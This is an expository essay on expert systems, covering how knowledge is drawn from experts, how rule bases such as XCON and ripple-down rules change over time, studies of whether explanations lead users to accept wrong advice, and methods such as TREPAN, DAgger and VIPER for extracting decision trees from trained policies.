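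Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People can report what they are attending to at the moment, so thinking aloud while solving a problem provides useful evidence. Reports become unreliable when the question comes later, asks for causes, or concerns something the person never attended to. In those cases people infer an answer. The question about the stockings asked for a cause, and the shoppers had probably paid no attention to position.

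On Ericsson and Simon's account, the usual interview for building an expert system was a poor method because it asked experts to explain in general terms how they made a certain kind of decision. Thinking aloud on a real case should work better, though it would still miss some of the reasoning, since a specialist who recognises a familiar pattern at once has few intermediate steps to report. This account partly supports Compton and Jansen, but not their word "never". Nisbett and Wilson's evidence also may not apply fully to clinicians, because shoppers with no stake in the answer may be worse at explaining a choice than a pathologist who explains diagnoses every day.

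### Rules from words and rules from cases

If the problem is how experts describe their decisions, rules drawn from the decisions themselves should match them better than rules drawn from the descriptions. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two kinds of rules in 1980 for diagnosing soybean diseases. Michalski, Davis and colleagues describe how both sets of rules worked in the resulting program, PLANT/ds, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*.

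For one set, the researchers turned plant pathologists' descriptions of their own diagnoses into formal rules. Each rule gave 80 per cent of the score to significant conditions and 20 per cent to confirmatory ones. The rule for powdery mildew had three significant conditions: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on their upper surface. Its two confirmatory conditions were low rainfall and a normal or higher temperature. A plant that met all three significant conditions and one confirmatory condition would score 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program suggested the disease with the highest score and listed any others that came close.

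A computer program produced the other set from a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed, by searching for combinations of conditions that separated one disease from the rest. Both sets of rules were then used to diagnose 340 cases.

| Result on 340 cases | Rules from pathologists' descriptions | Rules induced from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease came first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
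| Correct disease was among the suggestions | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The induced rules ranked the correct disease first in about 332 cases, compared with 244 for the pathologists' own rules. The correct disease was the one an expert had diagnosed, so the pathologists' rules often failed to reproduce the decisions of pathologists. Most of the difference was in the ranking, since the pathologists' rules nearly always included the correct disease somewhere in the list. This suggests that the pathologists had named relevant signs but that the written rules did not weigh them as the experts did. The weighting might not have been the pathologists' fault, because the researchers had assumed the 80:20 split.

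There are also doubts about the data. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) includes notes by Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham, who tried to repeat the analysis with a public copy of the cases. The copy had the expected 290 training cases and 340 test cases across 15 diseases, but she could not reproduce the published results even for simple rules. In 144 cases the stem was listed as both normal and fallen over, probably because someone had reversed the codes for "yes" and "no". Edwards suspected that her copy differed from the original data, and Bloedorn confirmed that it did. Her failure therefore doesn't refute the experiment, but the exact percentages still lack an independent check.

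Her notes also show how hard it can be to tell whether a rule or a record is wrong. The pathologists' rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases in her copy had above-normal rainfall. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule required normal or higher rainfall, and the induced rule required normal or lower. The cases in her public copy fitted the induced rule, while those in another file from Michalski's group fitted the pathologists' rule. Edwards could not determine which was correct.

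Rules induced from cases can also succeed for reasons an expert would find strange. The induced rule for purple seed stain had two alternative sets of conditions. One required normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, and did not mention purple. Those conditions may have been enough to pick out the disease among the 15 in the study, but they would be a poor guide if a farmer's crop had a seed disease that was not in the data.

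Researchers who extract rules from a trained network also work from decisions, so they avoid the problem of experts who misdescribe their own work. But the missing purple is a problem for them too, because extracted rules can match a network's decisions without reflecting how it makes them.

### How much of XCON's change was repair?

XCON, originally called R1, configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers chose processors, drives, cables and other parts from a long list, and XCON worked out whether the order was complete and how the parts should fit together. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year. That is about a dozen rules every working day. XCON still performed well enough, but it was becoming so hard to change that Digital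 developed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

This figure, often cited as evidence that knowledge goes out of date, does not separate the different reasons for changing rules. New products certainly required new rules, but a rule can also change because it was wrong from the start, because the program takes on a new job, or because someone finds a neater way to write it. McDermott's *The Formative Years* gives a breakdown by cause for a much earlier period, the second half of 1980, when the program grew from about 500 rules to about 850.

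| Reason for the new rules | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Supplying missing knowledge that problem reports had exposed | 100 |
| Configuring incomplete orders a second time, without adding parts | 50 |
| Following special guidelines for particular customers | 100 |
| Planning where cabinets would stand in a room | 100 |

None of these entries covers a new product. Digital's staff extended the program to another computer, the VAX-11/750, in October 1980, but McDermott gives no separate count of the rules this required. The 100 rules in the first row filled gaps that had been there from the start. The 50 in the second row also filled an original gap, this time between the program's specification and what the plants did. The program was specified to add any parts missing from an order, which was a main reason for building it, and about 20 per cent of orders were incomplete. But when a plant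 received an incomplete order, its staff assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that the program was less useful because it followed its specification and added the missing parts.

By this count, about 150 of the 350 new rules corrected an incomplete or mistaken picture of existing work. The other 200 mostly expanded what the program did, although the special guidelines for customers also reflected work that a group at Digital was already doing. The count probably understates the corrections, because it includes only new rules and not changes to existing ones.

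The problem reports provide another estimate of how often rules were wrong or missing. From May to December 1980, plant staff filed a report on about 40 per cent of the orders that the program processed. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors, and mistaken complaints. Wrong and missing rules therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the reports, or roughly 16 per cent of orders.

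This surprised people at Digital, because the program had done well in a formal test the previous autumn. Six experts had checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes. All were easy to fix, and most involved details that the people who normally configured systems would not have dealt with. Many at Digital then expected it to get at least 90 per cent of orders right. McDermott later explained that the program had been run on only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so it still lacked much of the knowledge it needed.

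The experts had not noticed the gaps either. For two parts of the task, they wrongly swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant. He believed them and wrote those parts as fixed procedures. He concluded that experts could supply much of their knowledge only after seeing the program make a mistake. Compton and Jansen later observed something similar.

Some changes came from rewriting the program rather than from errors or products. In early 1980 McDermott's group rewrote it in a newer version of its rule language and cut it from about 750 rules to 500, even though the rewritten program could do slightly more. The group eliminated about 150 of the old rules by removing redundancy, finding more general rules or simplifying the method. A count of changed rules that year would have been high, but very few of the changes reflected a change in how people configured computers.

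By 1987 new products probably caused a larger share of the changes, since XCON had to keep up with Digital's catalogue. But the 1980 figures show that half the rules could change in a year without half the knowledge going out of date. Similarly, rules extracted from a learned agent may need revision because the agent has changed or because the rules were never right.

### When a term comes to cover more

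A rule's effect can also change while its wording stays the same. Clancey noticed that terms in a rule base tended to become more general as people added rules, which he called concept broadening. Suppose someone writes a rule that prescribes a stronger drug for a "compromised host", with patients on steroids in mind. Later, someone working on a different infection adds a rule that counts pregnant patients as compromised hosts. The old rule now prescribes the stronger drug in pregnancy too, but a trace would still display it exactly as its author wrote it.

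In this kind of drift, the old rule matched its author's practice when it was new, and the practice has not changed since. The two now differ because another rule changed what one of the old rule's words covered. Such a rule does not fit neatly among either those that were wrong from the start or those that went out of date. In 1983 Clancey hoped that a better-organised program could prevent this drift, but ten years later he thought it was unavoidable whenever people extended a set of rules. He suggested that maintainers could allow for it by linking their design rationales to a library of cases.

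### Ripple-down rules

If experts can justify a decision only in context, a program should ask for justifications in context and keep them there. Compton and Jansen's method, ripple-down rules, works this way. Nobody edits or deletes a rule. When the program makes a mistake, the expert adds an exception that applies only where the mistake occurred. The program also stores the case that prompted the exception, called a cornerstone case, so it builds a library of cases as the rules grow.

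Richards illustrates the method with a program that identifies animals. The program starts with a default rule that gives no conclusion, and the expert then shows it five animals. The table follows that example, with one possible choice of condition for each rule.

| Animal shown | Program's answer | Rule the expert adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frog: croaks, breeds in water | None | Rule 1: if it croaks, it is a frog |
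| 2. Leopard: growls, has black spots, suckles its young | None | Rule 2, which the program tries if Rule 1 fails: if it has black spots, it is a leopard |
| 3. Toad: croaks, has black spots and short back legs, breeds in water | Frog | Rule 3, an exception to Rule 1: if it has short back legs, it is a toad |
| 4. Tiger: growls, has stripes, suckles its young | None | Rule 4, which the program tries if Rules 1 and 2 fail: if it has stripes, it is a tiger |
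| 5. Panther: has black spots and black fur, suckles its young | Leopard | Rule 5, an exception to Rule 2: if its fur is black, it is a panther |

The third row shows how a correction works:

1. The toad croaks, so Rule 1 succeeds and the program answers "frog". It does not try Rule 2, because it tries that rule only when Rule 1 fails.
2. The expert rejects the answer and enters "toad".
3. The program retrieves the frog, which is the cornerstone case for Rule 1, and compares it with the toad. The toad has black spots and short back legs, and the record of the frog mentions neither.
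4. The expert chooses at least one of these differences as the condition for the new rule, in this case the short back legs.
5. The program attaches Rule 3 to Rule 1 as an exception and stores the toad as its cornerstone case.

From then on, whenever an animal croaks, the program checks for short back legs before it answers "frog". The original frog still gets the right answer because it does not meet the new condition. To explain an answer, the program lists every condition on the path, including those that failed. For the panther, the explanation would be that the animal does not croak, has black spots and has black fur.

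The method asks for the kind of statement that Compton and Jansen thought experts could make reliably. With both cases on the screen, the expert says why this animal is a toad and not a frog, without having to say how to recognise toads in general. The program then records a distinguishing feature, such as toads' short back legs, but not the reason for it, which is the kind of information that MYCIN's rules also lacked.

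Gaines and Compton give a medical example from a rebuilt version of GARVAN-ES1. One rule gave diagnosis 11 to patients with high TSH. A new patient had high TSH, but her correct diagnosis was 15. Her record differed from the cornerstone case in three ways: it marked her as sick, lacked the entry "ovulatory", and had an additional borderline TSH reading. The expert made sickness the only condition of the exception. A more cautious expert could have written a narrower rule that required all three differences. The method limits the choice to features that separate the two cases, but the expert still has to judge which ones matter.

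The main advantage of ripple-down rules is that each change has a limited effect. In an ordinary rule base, a small change can interact with rules elsewhere and have large consequences. A new ripple-down rule can alter the conclusion only for cases that one existing rule used to decide, so the expert has to consider only those cases. If two patients have identical records but different diagnoses, the expert can also add a new item to the record that separates them, which a program that induces rules from a fixed database cannot do.

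Even so, the check against cornerstone cases covers only stored cases, and the program stores a case only when it leads to a new rule. Suppose the next frog has short back legs. The program would have identified it correctly before Rule 3 was added but will now classify it as a toad, and checking the rule against the stored cases would not have revealed the problem. Someone has to notice the error before the method can be used to correct it.

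The ban on deleting anything works well when an early rule was roughly right but too general. It suits some other kinds of drift less well. If a laboratory replaced its equipment and all the normal ranges moved, the expert might have to add exceptions to much of the rule base, and the obsolete rules would remain underneath.

### What the rebuilt system could prove

When the builders of GARVAN-ES1 reconstructed it with ripple-down rules, they replaced about 650 complicated rules with some 550 simpler ones. They could also develop rules around forty times faster, going from about two in an eight-hour day to ten an hour. A successor, PEIRS, used the method from the start and went into routine use in chemical pathology. Menzies notes that its users budgeted permanently for maintenance because they expected an expert to review its reports and change some of the rules every day.

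These figures show that the method made rules quicker to write, but they are weaker evidence for the theory behind it. The people who rebuilt the system already had the old version and years of experience with its mistakes, so they would probably have worked faster with any method. The number of rules written per hour also does not measure how often the rules are right.

Menzies accepted that knowledge depends on context and changes as people use it, and he regarded ripple-down rules as one of several possible responses. But he thought the field's few experiments were too poorly controlled to show which response worked, and he called for a new experiment to compare them. He applied the same standard to evidence against this view of knowledge. In one study of nine applications, developers who reused standard problem-solving components took 1 to 17 days, compared with 63 to 250 days without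 them. That seems to show that knowledge can be moved between contexts, but Menzies objected that the researchers had not properly controlled what the developers produced. The figures for the rebuilt GARVAN system need a similar control.

The growth of the original GARVAN rules also has more than one possible explanation. Menzies took it as support for the idea that using knowledge changes it, and he repeated in a later survey, *Knowledge maintenance* (1999), that a rule base may never settle even when its subject does. But he also cites experiments by Jason Catlett in which no expert had to explain anything. Catlett used a program to learn decision trees for eleven problems, first from half of the available cases and then from all of them. With all the cases, the trees made slightly fewer errors, an average reduction of 0.97 per cent, but were on average 53 per cent larger. Rules can therefore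 keep growing because new cases keep revealing rare exceptions, even if nobody has misdescribed anything and the practice has stayed the same.

A fairer test of Compton and Jansen's theory would have the same experts produce rules for the same cases in two ways, by general interview and by correcting one case at a time, with equal hours for each. Researchers would then compare both sets of rules with the experts' own decisions on new cases. If the interview rules did just as well, GARVAN-ES1's problems would have come mainly from rare cases and tangled rules, rather than from experts' inability to report how they decide.

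## Did explanations lead users to accept wrong advice?

When a rule no longer matches the practice it is supposed to record, the person who receives its advice may be the last one who can stop a mistake. Lacave and Díez (2004) claimed in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* that without explanations, users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would be reluctant to accept a right one. Researchers often tested whether explanations make people accept advice, but rarely whether they help people reject it.

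MYCIN's builders did not get as far as testing either. Scott and colleagues assumed that people are more likely to accept a program if it can explain its actions. The builders had planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards, where they could have seen whether physicians followed its advice. But according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, their closing account of the project, they never ran that trial and retired the program's rules on infectious disease in 1978. Other developers copied the explanation facility anyway. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) observed in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* that people had taken the need for explanations for granted since MYCIN, without any theory of why users would want them.

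### What physicians asked for

The assumption did have some support from physicians. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 of them what a program that gave clinical advice should be able to do. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 taught at Stanford's medical school or practised nearby. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives seven of these requirements.

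| Requirement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

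Of the survey's 15 requirements, explanation came first and never making an incorrect diagnosis came second to last. The survey cannot show how physicians would have ranked explanation against ordinary accuracy, because both requirements about accuracy demanded perfection, which no human consultant could offer either. The list did not include a more reasonable requirement, such as being right as often as a specialist.

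Teach and Shortliffe nevertheless thought it clear that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressive. Their questionnaire recorded what physicians said they wanted, but none of them had to decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice, and 46 per cent of them had no experience with computers. The sample was also narrow. Almost everyone in the first group was an academic or had links to a university, and only 41 per cent of the physicians in the second group returned the form. Teach and Shortliffe warn in a footnote against generalising with certainty to the whole country, although they write in their recommendations that there was no reason to expect a markedly different result elsewhere.

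The wish for explanations did not seem to come from ignorance of what such programs could do. Half of those who took the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average rating across all 15 requirements rose from 0.44 to 0.72, and the requirements ranked in the same order as before.

Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a program justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". These goals can conflict, because an explanation that persuades physicians without helping them understand the grounds for a recommendation makes them more likely to follow it but no better able to judge it. Following it benefits the patient only when it is better than what the physician would have done alone.

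### Satisfaction, agreement and correct decisions

Studies of explanation measured three outcomes that people often confused. Satisfaction is how highly users rate a system, such as for usefulness, trustworthiness or ease of use. Agreement is how closely users' decisions follow the system's advice. Correctness is whether those decisions are right by a standard that does not depend on the system.

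Users can be dissatisfied with a system that helps them. *An analysis of users reactions to an expert advisory system* (1995) describes two experiments with ADGAME, an expert system that advised players of a competitive business game. Players were reluctant to use it when they had a choice, and they doubted that it would help them learn or make them more confident in their decisions. The only benefit they expected was saving time. ADGAME did not save them time, but it seemed to make them more effective.

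Agreement is also a poor substitute for correctness. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 cases and a user working alone is right in 70. Each case has two possible answers, and the user's mistakes are independent of the program's. Then both are right in 56 cases and both are wrong in 6. They disagree in the other 38, of which the program gets 24 right and the user 14. The user's final accuracy depends on which answers they choose in those 38 cases.

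| What the user does when the program disagrees | Final decisions that match the program | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 62 | 70 |
| Switches half the time, at random | 81 | 75 |
| Switches in 90% of cases where the program is right and 30% where it is wrong | 88 | 87 |
| Always switches | 100 | 80 |

Suppose the program adds an explanation so convincing that everyone always switches to the program's answer. Stubborn users, who used to keep their own answers, would go from 70 correct decisions to 80, but users who had been good at spotting the program's mistakes would drop from 87 to 80. Agreement would rise in both groups, so a researcher who measured only agreement would report success for both.

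Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) analysed this problem with probabilities in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* They found that the value of a fallible aid depends heavily on whether users can recognise when the aid, or their own judgement, is likely to be wrong. Without that ability, considering the advice and sometimes rejecting it does more harm than good. The second row of the table is an example, since the user would have done better by always switching.

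Lehner and colleagues also showed that people can do worse with an aid than without one, even if the aid alone does significantly better than they do. In the example above, users would make about 69 correct decisions, compared with 70 on their own, if they switched in 90 per cent of the cases where the program was wrong but only half of those where it was right. This might happen if the program's mistakes came with more convincing explanations than its correct answers.

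### What made advice more convincing

Experiments mostly supported the builders' assumption that explanations make users more likely to accept advice. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. The auditors saw three types of explanation: a trace of the reasoning, a justification of the conclusion, and an account of the system's strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most.

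This fits the earlier complaints about MYCIN's traces. But Ye and Johnson pointed out that in a field like auditing nobody can readily verify whether a decision was correct, so a convincing justification that was not the program's real reason would be hard to detect. They expected their findings to hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to check. In those fields, a rise in users' agreement with the advice is especially weak evidence that the advice was right.

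The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found that people who received justifications rated the system higher even on ease of use, which the justifications did not change. A good explanation might also make a program seem more accurate than it is.

The wording of an explanation can have a similar effect. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, tested this with 116 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. (A DSS, or decision support system, typically bases its advice on a model rather than on an expert's rules.) Each student saw 30 graphs of past data, each with a forecast of the next value and a range meant to contain that value 95 per cent of the time. The students then made their own final forecasts. They all received the same graphs and forecasts,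 but the explanations were either short or long and sounded either confident or unsure.

Students stayed closer to the suggested ranges when the explanations were long and confident. Giving more weight to a longer explanation may be sensible, because it can contain more information. Giving more weight to a confident one is harder to defend, because the researchers chose the tone for the experiment. The same forecast could come with either a confident or a hesitant explanation, so the tone did not indicate which forecasts would turn out to be right.

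People may also trust an explanation because it comes from a computer. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) asked 84 people to judge advice attributed to either an expert system or a human adviser. The arguments were the same, but people thought the expert system was more objective and rational. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and was written in the style of production rules. So although MYCIN's if-then format let users inspect its reasoning, it may also have made some of them feel there was less to check.

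Gönül and colleagues describe an experiment by Yvonne Wærn and Robert Ramberg in which people trusted human advisers more than computers on easy tasks. On hard tasks, which they rarely got right themselves, they seemed to trust computers more. If this pattern is general, people rely on computers most when they are least able to notice a mistake.

### Novices and experts

Experts should be harder to mislead than novices, and novices do seem easier to persuade. Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, asked groups of experts and groups of novices to assess a company applying for a loan. Each group had five years of the company's financial statements and rated six aspects of its condition, such as liquidity and management quality, from 1 to 10. The groups also used FINALYZER, a simulated expert system based on the reasoning of six senior financial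 analysts. It offered analyses of the company, explanations of how and why it had reached each conclusion, and general explanations of financial concepts, but left the ratings to the users.

Novices moved closer to the analysts' ratings than experts did, and found the system more useful. Nah and Benbasat treated the ratings on which the six analysts had agreed as correct. This was practical for a question with no certain answer, but it defined correctness as agreement with the analysts, so a group that noticed a real weakness all six had missed would have scored lower.

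The experts' resistance did not necessarily reflect good judgement, either. Nah and Benbasat had predicted it partly because experts know more and so can better criticise advice, and partly because they defend their existing opinions when challenged. The experiment could not separate these causes, since both would keep an expert's ratings away from the analysts'.

Experts also respond to explanations when they choose to read them. Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, studied 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners or managers and 82 more junior. Most earlier experiments had used simulations that offered explanations only after the recommendation. This study used a fully working system that also explained general relationships between pieces of information while users were still entering data.

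The junior staff (novices) made more use of the explanations given before the recommendation, while the senior staff (experts) mainly used those given after it. Novices also tended to look up facts and concepts, while experts looked more at the procedure the system had followed. Users were more likely to follow the recommendation when explanations were available, and experts who opened more of the explanations given after the recommendation followed it more closely. Arnold and colleagues measured whether users followed the advice, so their results do not show whether the explanations helped the experts recognise good advice or merely reduced their doubts.

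### When users looked at explanations

An explanation can help someone catch a mistake only if that person reads it. In their 1999 review, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat identified three situations in which explanations matter to users: when the output looks wrong to them, when they want to learn, and when they lack knowledge they need to take part in solving the problem. Users tend not to read an explanation if getting it takes too much effort. Results in the dissertation on variations in explanation suggest that having to press even one key may affect whether someone looks.

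People who open an explanation because the advice looks odd can use it to investigate. But the most dangerous mistakes often look normal, so users have no such reason to open the explanation. Correct advice may also look odd to a user with a mistaken belief, which the explanation can then correct.

Gregor and Benbasat recommended that systems give explanations specific to the case at hand, displaying them automatically when this won't get in the way and providing them through links otherwise. Automatic display would show explanations to people who would not have asked for them, but it could not ensure that those people read them critically.

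### When the advice was wrong

Only experiments that include wrong advice can show misplaced trust. Ye and Johnson, Nah and Benbasat, and Arnold and colleagues did not deliberately give participants wrong advice, so a rise in agreement in their studies could have been entirely justified. One other experiment did include wrong advice.

Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, gave 71 people a series of cases with incorrect advice from an expert system. Thirty-six agreed with the system every time. They reported less mental effort than the other 35, thought the cases were easier, and remembered less when he questioned them afterwards. He concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system.

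He based this interpretation on the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory of persuasion. According to the theory, people may change their minds by thinking carefully about an argument or by responding to a superficial cue, such as the presenter's apparent expertise. People who lack the knowledge or motivation to examine the argument are more likely to rely on the cue. An expert system that displays its reasoning provides an argument, but the display is also a cue because it may look like evidence of expertise even to someone who does not read it.

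Dijkstra did not assign people to agree or disagree with the system, so the two groups being compared may have differed from the start. For example, people who found the cases easy might have put in less effort and accepted whatever answer came first. Whatever the cause, about half the participants never rejected advice that was always wrong. A more accurate explanation would have done little to help those who barely looked at the one they had.

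Dijkstra's comparison shows that people accepted wrong advice from an expert system, but not that explanations caused them to accept it. Testing that would require giving people the same wrong advice with and without an explanation, and doing the same with correct advice. Explanations that made people more willing to accept correct advice and less willing to accept wrong advice would be helping them judge, while explanations that increased acceptance of both equally would only be persuading them. The experiments on agreement varied the explanation but not whether the advice was right, and Dijkstra's main comparison was between people who always agreed with wrong advice and people who did not. The evidence makes it plausible that explanations led some users to accept wrong advice, but does not show how often.

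### Where explanations helped

There is also substantial evidence that explanations help people learn and decide. Gregor and Benbasat's review concluded that well-designed explanations had improved performance, learning and users' opinions of the systems. *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* describes Shirley Gregor's later field experiment with 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. People used explanations more when they had to solve the problem jointly with the system. Gönül and colleagues cite research on a cooperative task in which people who used explanations more also performed better, though more capable or careful users might have done both anyway.

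Studies of whole systems are less clear about the part explanations played. Nah and Benbasat describe one experiment in which an expert system improved accuracy more for inexperienced users than for experienced ones, and another in which groups of novices did better with a system than without. In a third study, a system did not improve novice groups' performance, satisfaction or confidence. Users of an expert system receive its conclusions as well as its explanations, so better results might come from either. Nah and Benbasat's own earlier experiment found that explanations were mainly responsible for moving groups' judgements, but this finding was also about agreement.

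There is also a good argument for persuading users who are too sceptical. Gönül and colleagues describe experiments in which people kept ignoring a program's good advice even though they could see it outperforming them and were paid for performance. Surveys of sales forecasting found that managers often adjusted a program's forecasts and made them worse. These people resemble the stubborn users in the arithmetic above, who would have made ten more correct decisions per hundred if an explanation had convinced them to follow the program.

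Explanations can also help someone trace wrong advice to its source, as they did in Davis's session with TEIRESIAS. But Davis knew the diagnosis of *Pseudomonas* was wrong before he asked for an explanation. A novice who saw nothing odd in it might never have asked.

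## How are readable rules extracted from a learned policy?

Michalski and Chilausky's soybean experiment drew rules from experts' decisions as well as from their descriptions. In the early 1990s researchers tried learning from decisions in physical skills, which are even harder to put into words. For *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues recorded people flying a simulated aircraft and built an autopilot from the logs. Within a few years others had replaced the human expert with a trained neural network. The basic procedure is still to collect many situations, note the action the expert or network chose in each, and fit a small set of rules to those choices. The methods differ mainly in how they select the situations and which mistakes they are chiefly designed to avoid.

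### Rules from pilots and rules from networks

*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the flying experiment. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off through two turns to landing. The simulator saved the state of the aircraft whenever a pilot moved a control, which gave about 90,000 records. The researchers divided the route into seven stages. They kept each pilot's data separate because people can fly the same route in different ways, for instance by holding altitude with the throttle or with the elevators. For each pilot and stage, a program then built four decision trees, one each for the elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps.

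One pilot's take-off rule for the elevator was to hold the stick level if the nose's elevation was above 4, and otherwise to pull back hard once the plane was moving. But the nose usually rose to about 11, close to what the pilot achieved, because the autopilot also copied the pilot's reaction delay. Someone who read the rule without knowing about the delay would have expected a much shallower climb.

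To get rules this short, the researchers pruned each tree, cutting off branches until it could no longer control the plane, and kept the smallest version that still worked. Pruning removed the pilots' slips and corrections, so the autopilot flew very smoothly and the rules described tidier flying than the pilots' own. But the autopilot could fail completely in situations that the logs did not contain. Bratko (1997) also wanted to use such rules to understand what exceptional operators were doing and why, so that others could learn from them.

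Researchers can query a trained network as often as they like, whereas a pilot can fly only so many times. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, described a program from the mid-1990s called TREPAN that uses this advantage to extract a decision tree from a network. The networks in the paper classified cases, such as patients with and without heart disease. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of examples near the bottom of a tree, because each comparison divides them further. TREPAN generates new cases that satisfy every comparison on the path to a node and uses the network to classify them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each comparison.

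TREPAN grows the tree where it could gain the most agreement with the network. It scores each unfinished node by multiplying the share of cases that reach the node by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. If 40 per cent of cases reach a node and the two disagree on 5 per cent of them, the node scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A node that only 10 per cent of cases reach, with disagreement on 40 per cent of them, scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. On all four tasks, TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees built directly from the data, and they agreed with the networks on 86 to 96 per cent of test cases.

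TREPAN generates the value of each feature separately, so some of its artificial patients may have a combination of values that no real patient has. The network still classifies these patients, and TREPAN builds the tree partly from those classifications.

At least some researchers saw a connection with expert systems at the time. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) cites work on explanations in expert systems and on using neural networks to acquire knowledge for those systems.

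### DAgger

A policy is harder to copy than a classifier because an agent's actions affect which situations it faces next. Suppose a network always keeps a pole within 2 degrees of upright. A tree trained on records of the network's behaviour gets examples only of nearly upright poles. If the tree makes one wrong push and the pole tips to 5 degrees, its training data doesn't cover that situation, so it may push the wrong way again. Li, Yu and colleagues note in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) that the loss in performance from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

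Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a remedy called DAgger in 2011. Researchers call the network the teacher and the simpler model the student. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the teacher and record each state with the action it chose.
2. Train a student on these records.
3. Run the student and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
4. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those states, and add the answers to the records.
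5. Train a new student on all the records, then return to step 3.

After one round, the records for the pole would include some at 5 degrees, each with the push the network would make there.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) tested how much this helps on a simulated moon landing. Rule lists trained only on the teacher's own flights crashed at every level of detail tried, even though the more detailed lists agreed with the teacher more often. With DAgger, the most detailed list had a return of 155, compared with the teacher's 221.

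DAgger has two drawbacks. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, point out that the teacher must be available throughout, so a fixed set of logs is not enough. Li and colleagues warn that the student may collect states the teacher would never reach, and that these affect the tree's structure. A small tree has few comparisons. Using some of them to recover from its own mistakes makes sense if the tree will balance the pole, but if it is meant to describe how the network normally behaves, those comparisons describe situations the network avoids.

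### VIPER, line by line

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues changed this in VIPER, the method behind the cart-pole and Pong trees described earlier. It takes five inputs: the task, the network, the network's Q-values, the number of runs in each round (M), and the number of rounds (N). The algorithm has eight lines, here put into words:

1. Start with an empty set of records.
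2. Use the network as the first policy.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 7 N times.
4. Run the latest policy M times, and record every state it reaches with the action the network would take there.
5. Add these records to those from earlier rounds.
6. Draw a new training set at random from all the records, giving each state a chance in proportion to its weight.
7. Train a decision tree on this set, which becomes the latest policy.
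8. After the last round, test all the trees and return the best one.

Only line 6 differs in substance from DAgger. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the value of the network's own action in that state, and the minimum is taken over all the available actions a. The weight is therefore the gap between what the network expects to earn and what it would earn after the worst possible choice. When a pole is nearly upright, either push leaves time to recover, so the gap is small. When the pole is about to fall, the wrong push loses all future reward and the gap is large.

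Suppose the records contain 100 states. The gap is 0.01 in 98 of them and 10 in the other two. The 98 ordinary states have a total weight of 0.98 and the two critical states have a total weight of 20. The critical states therefore receive 20 / 20.98, or about 95 per cent, of the resampling weight, and make up about the same share of the new training set.

Line 7 uses CART, a standard tree-building method that repeatedly picks the comparison that best separates the actions. The two critical states make up most of this training set, so they have the most influence on which comparisons CART picks. A tree that matched the network in all 98 ordinary states but neither critical one would have a fidelity of 98 per cent, yet be wrong on about 95 per cent of the training examples.

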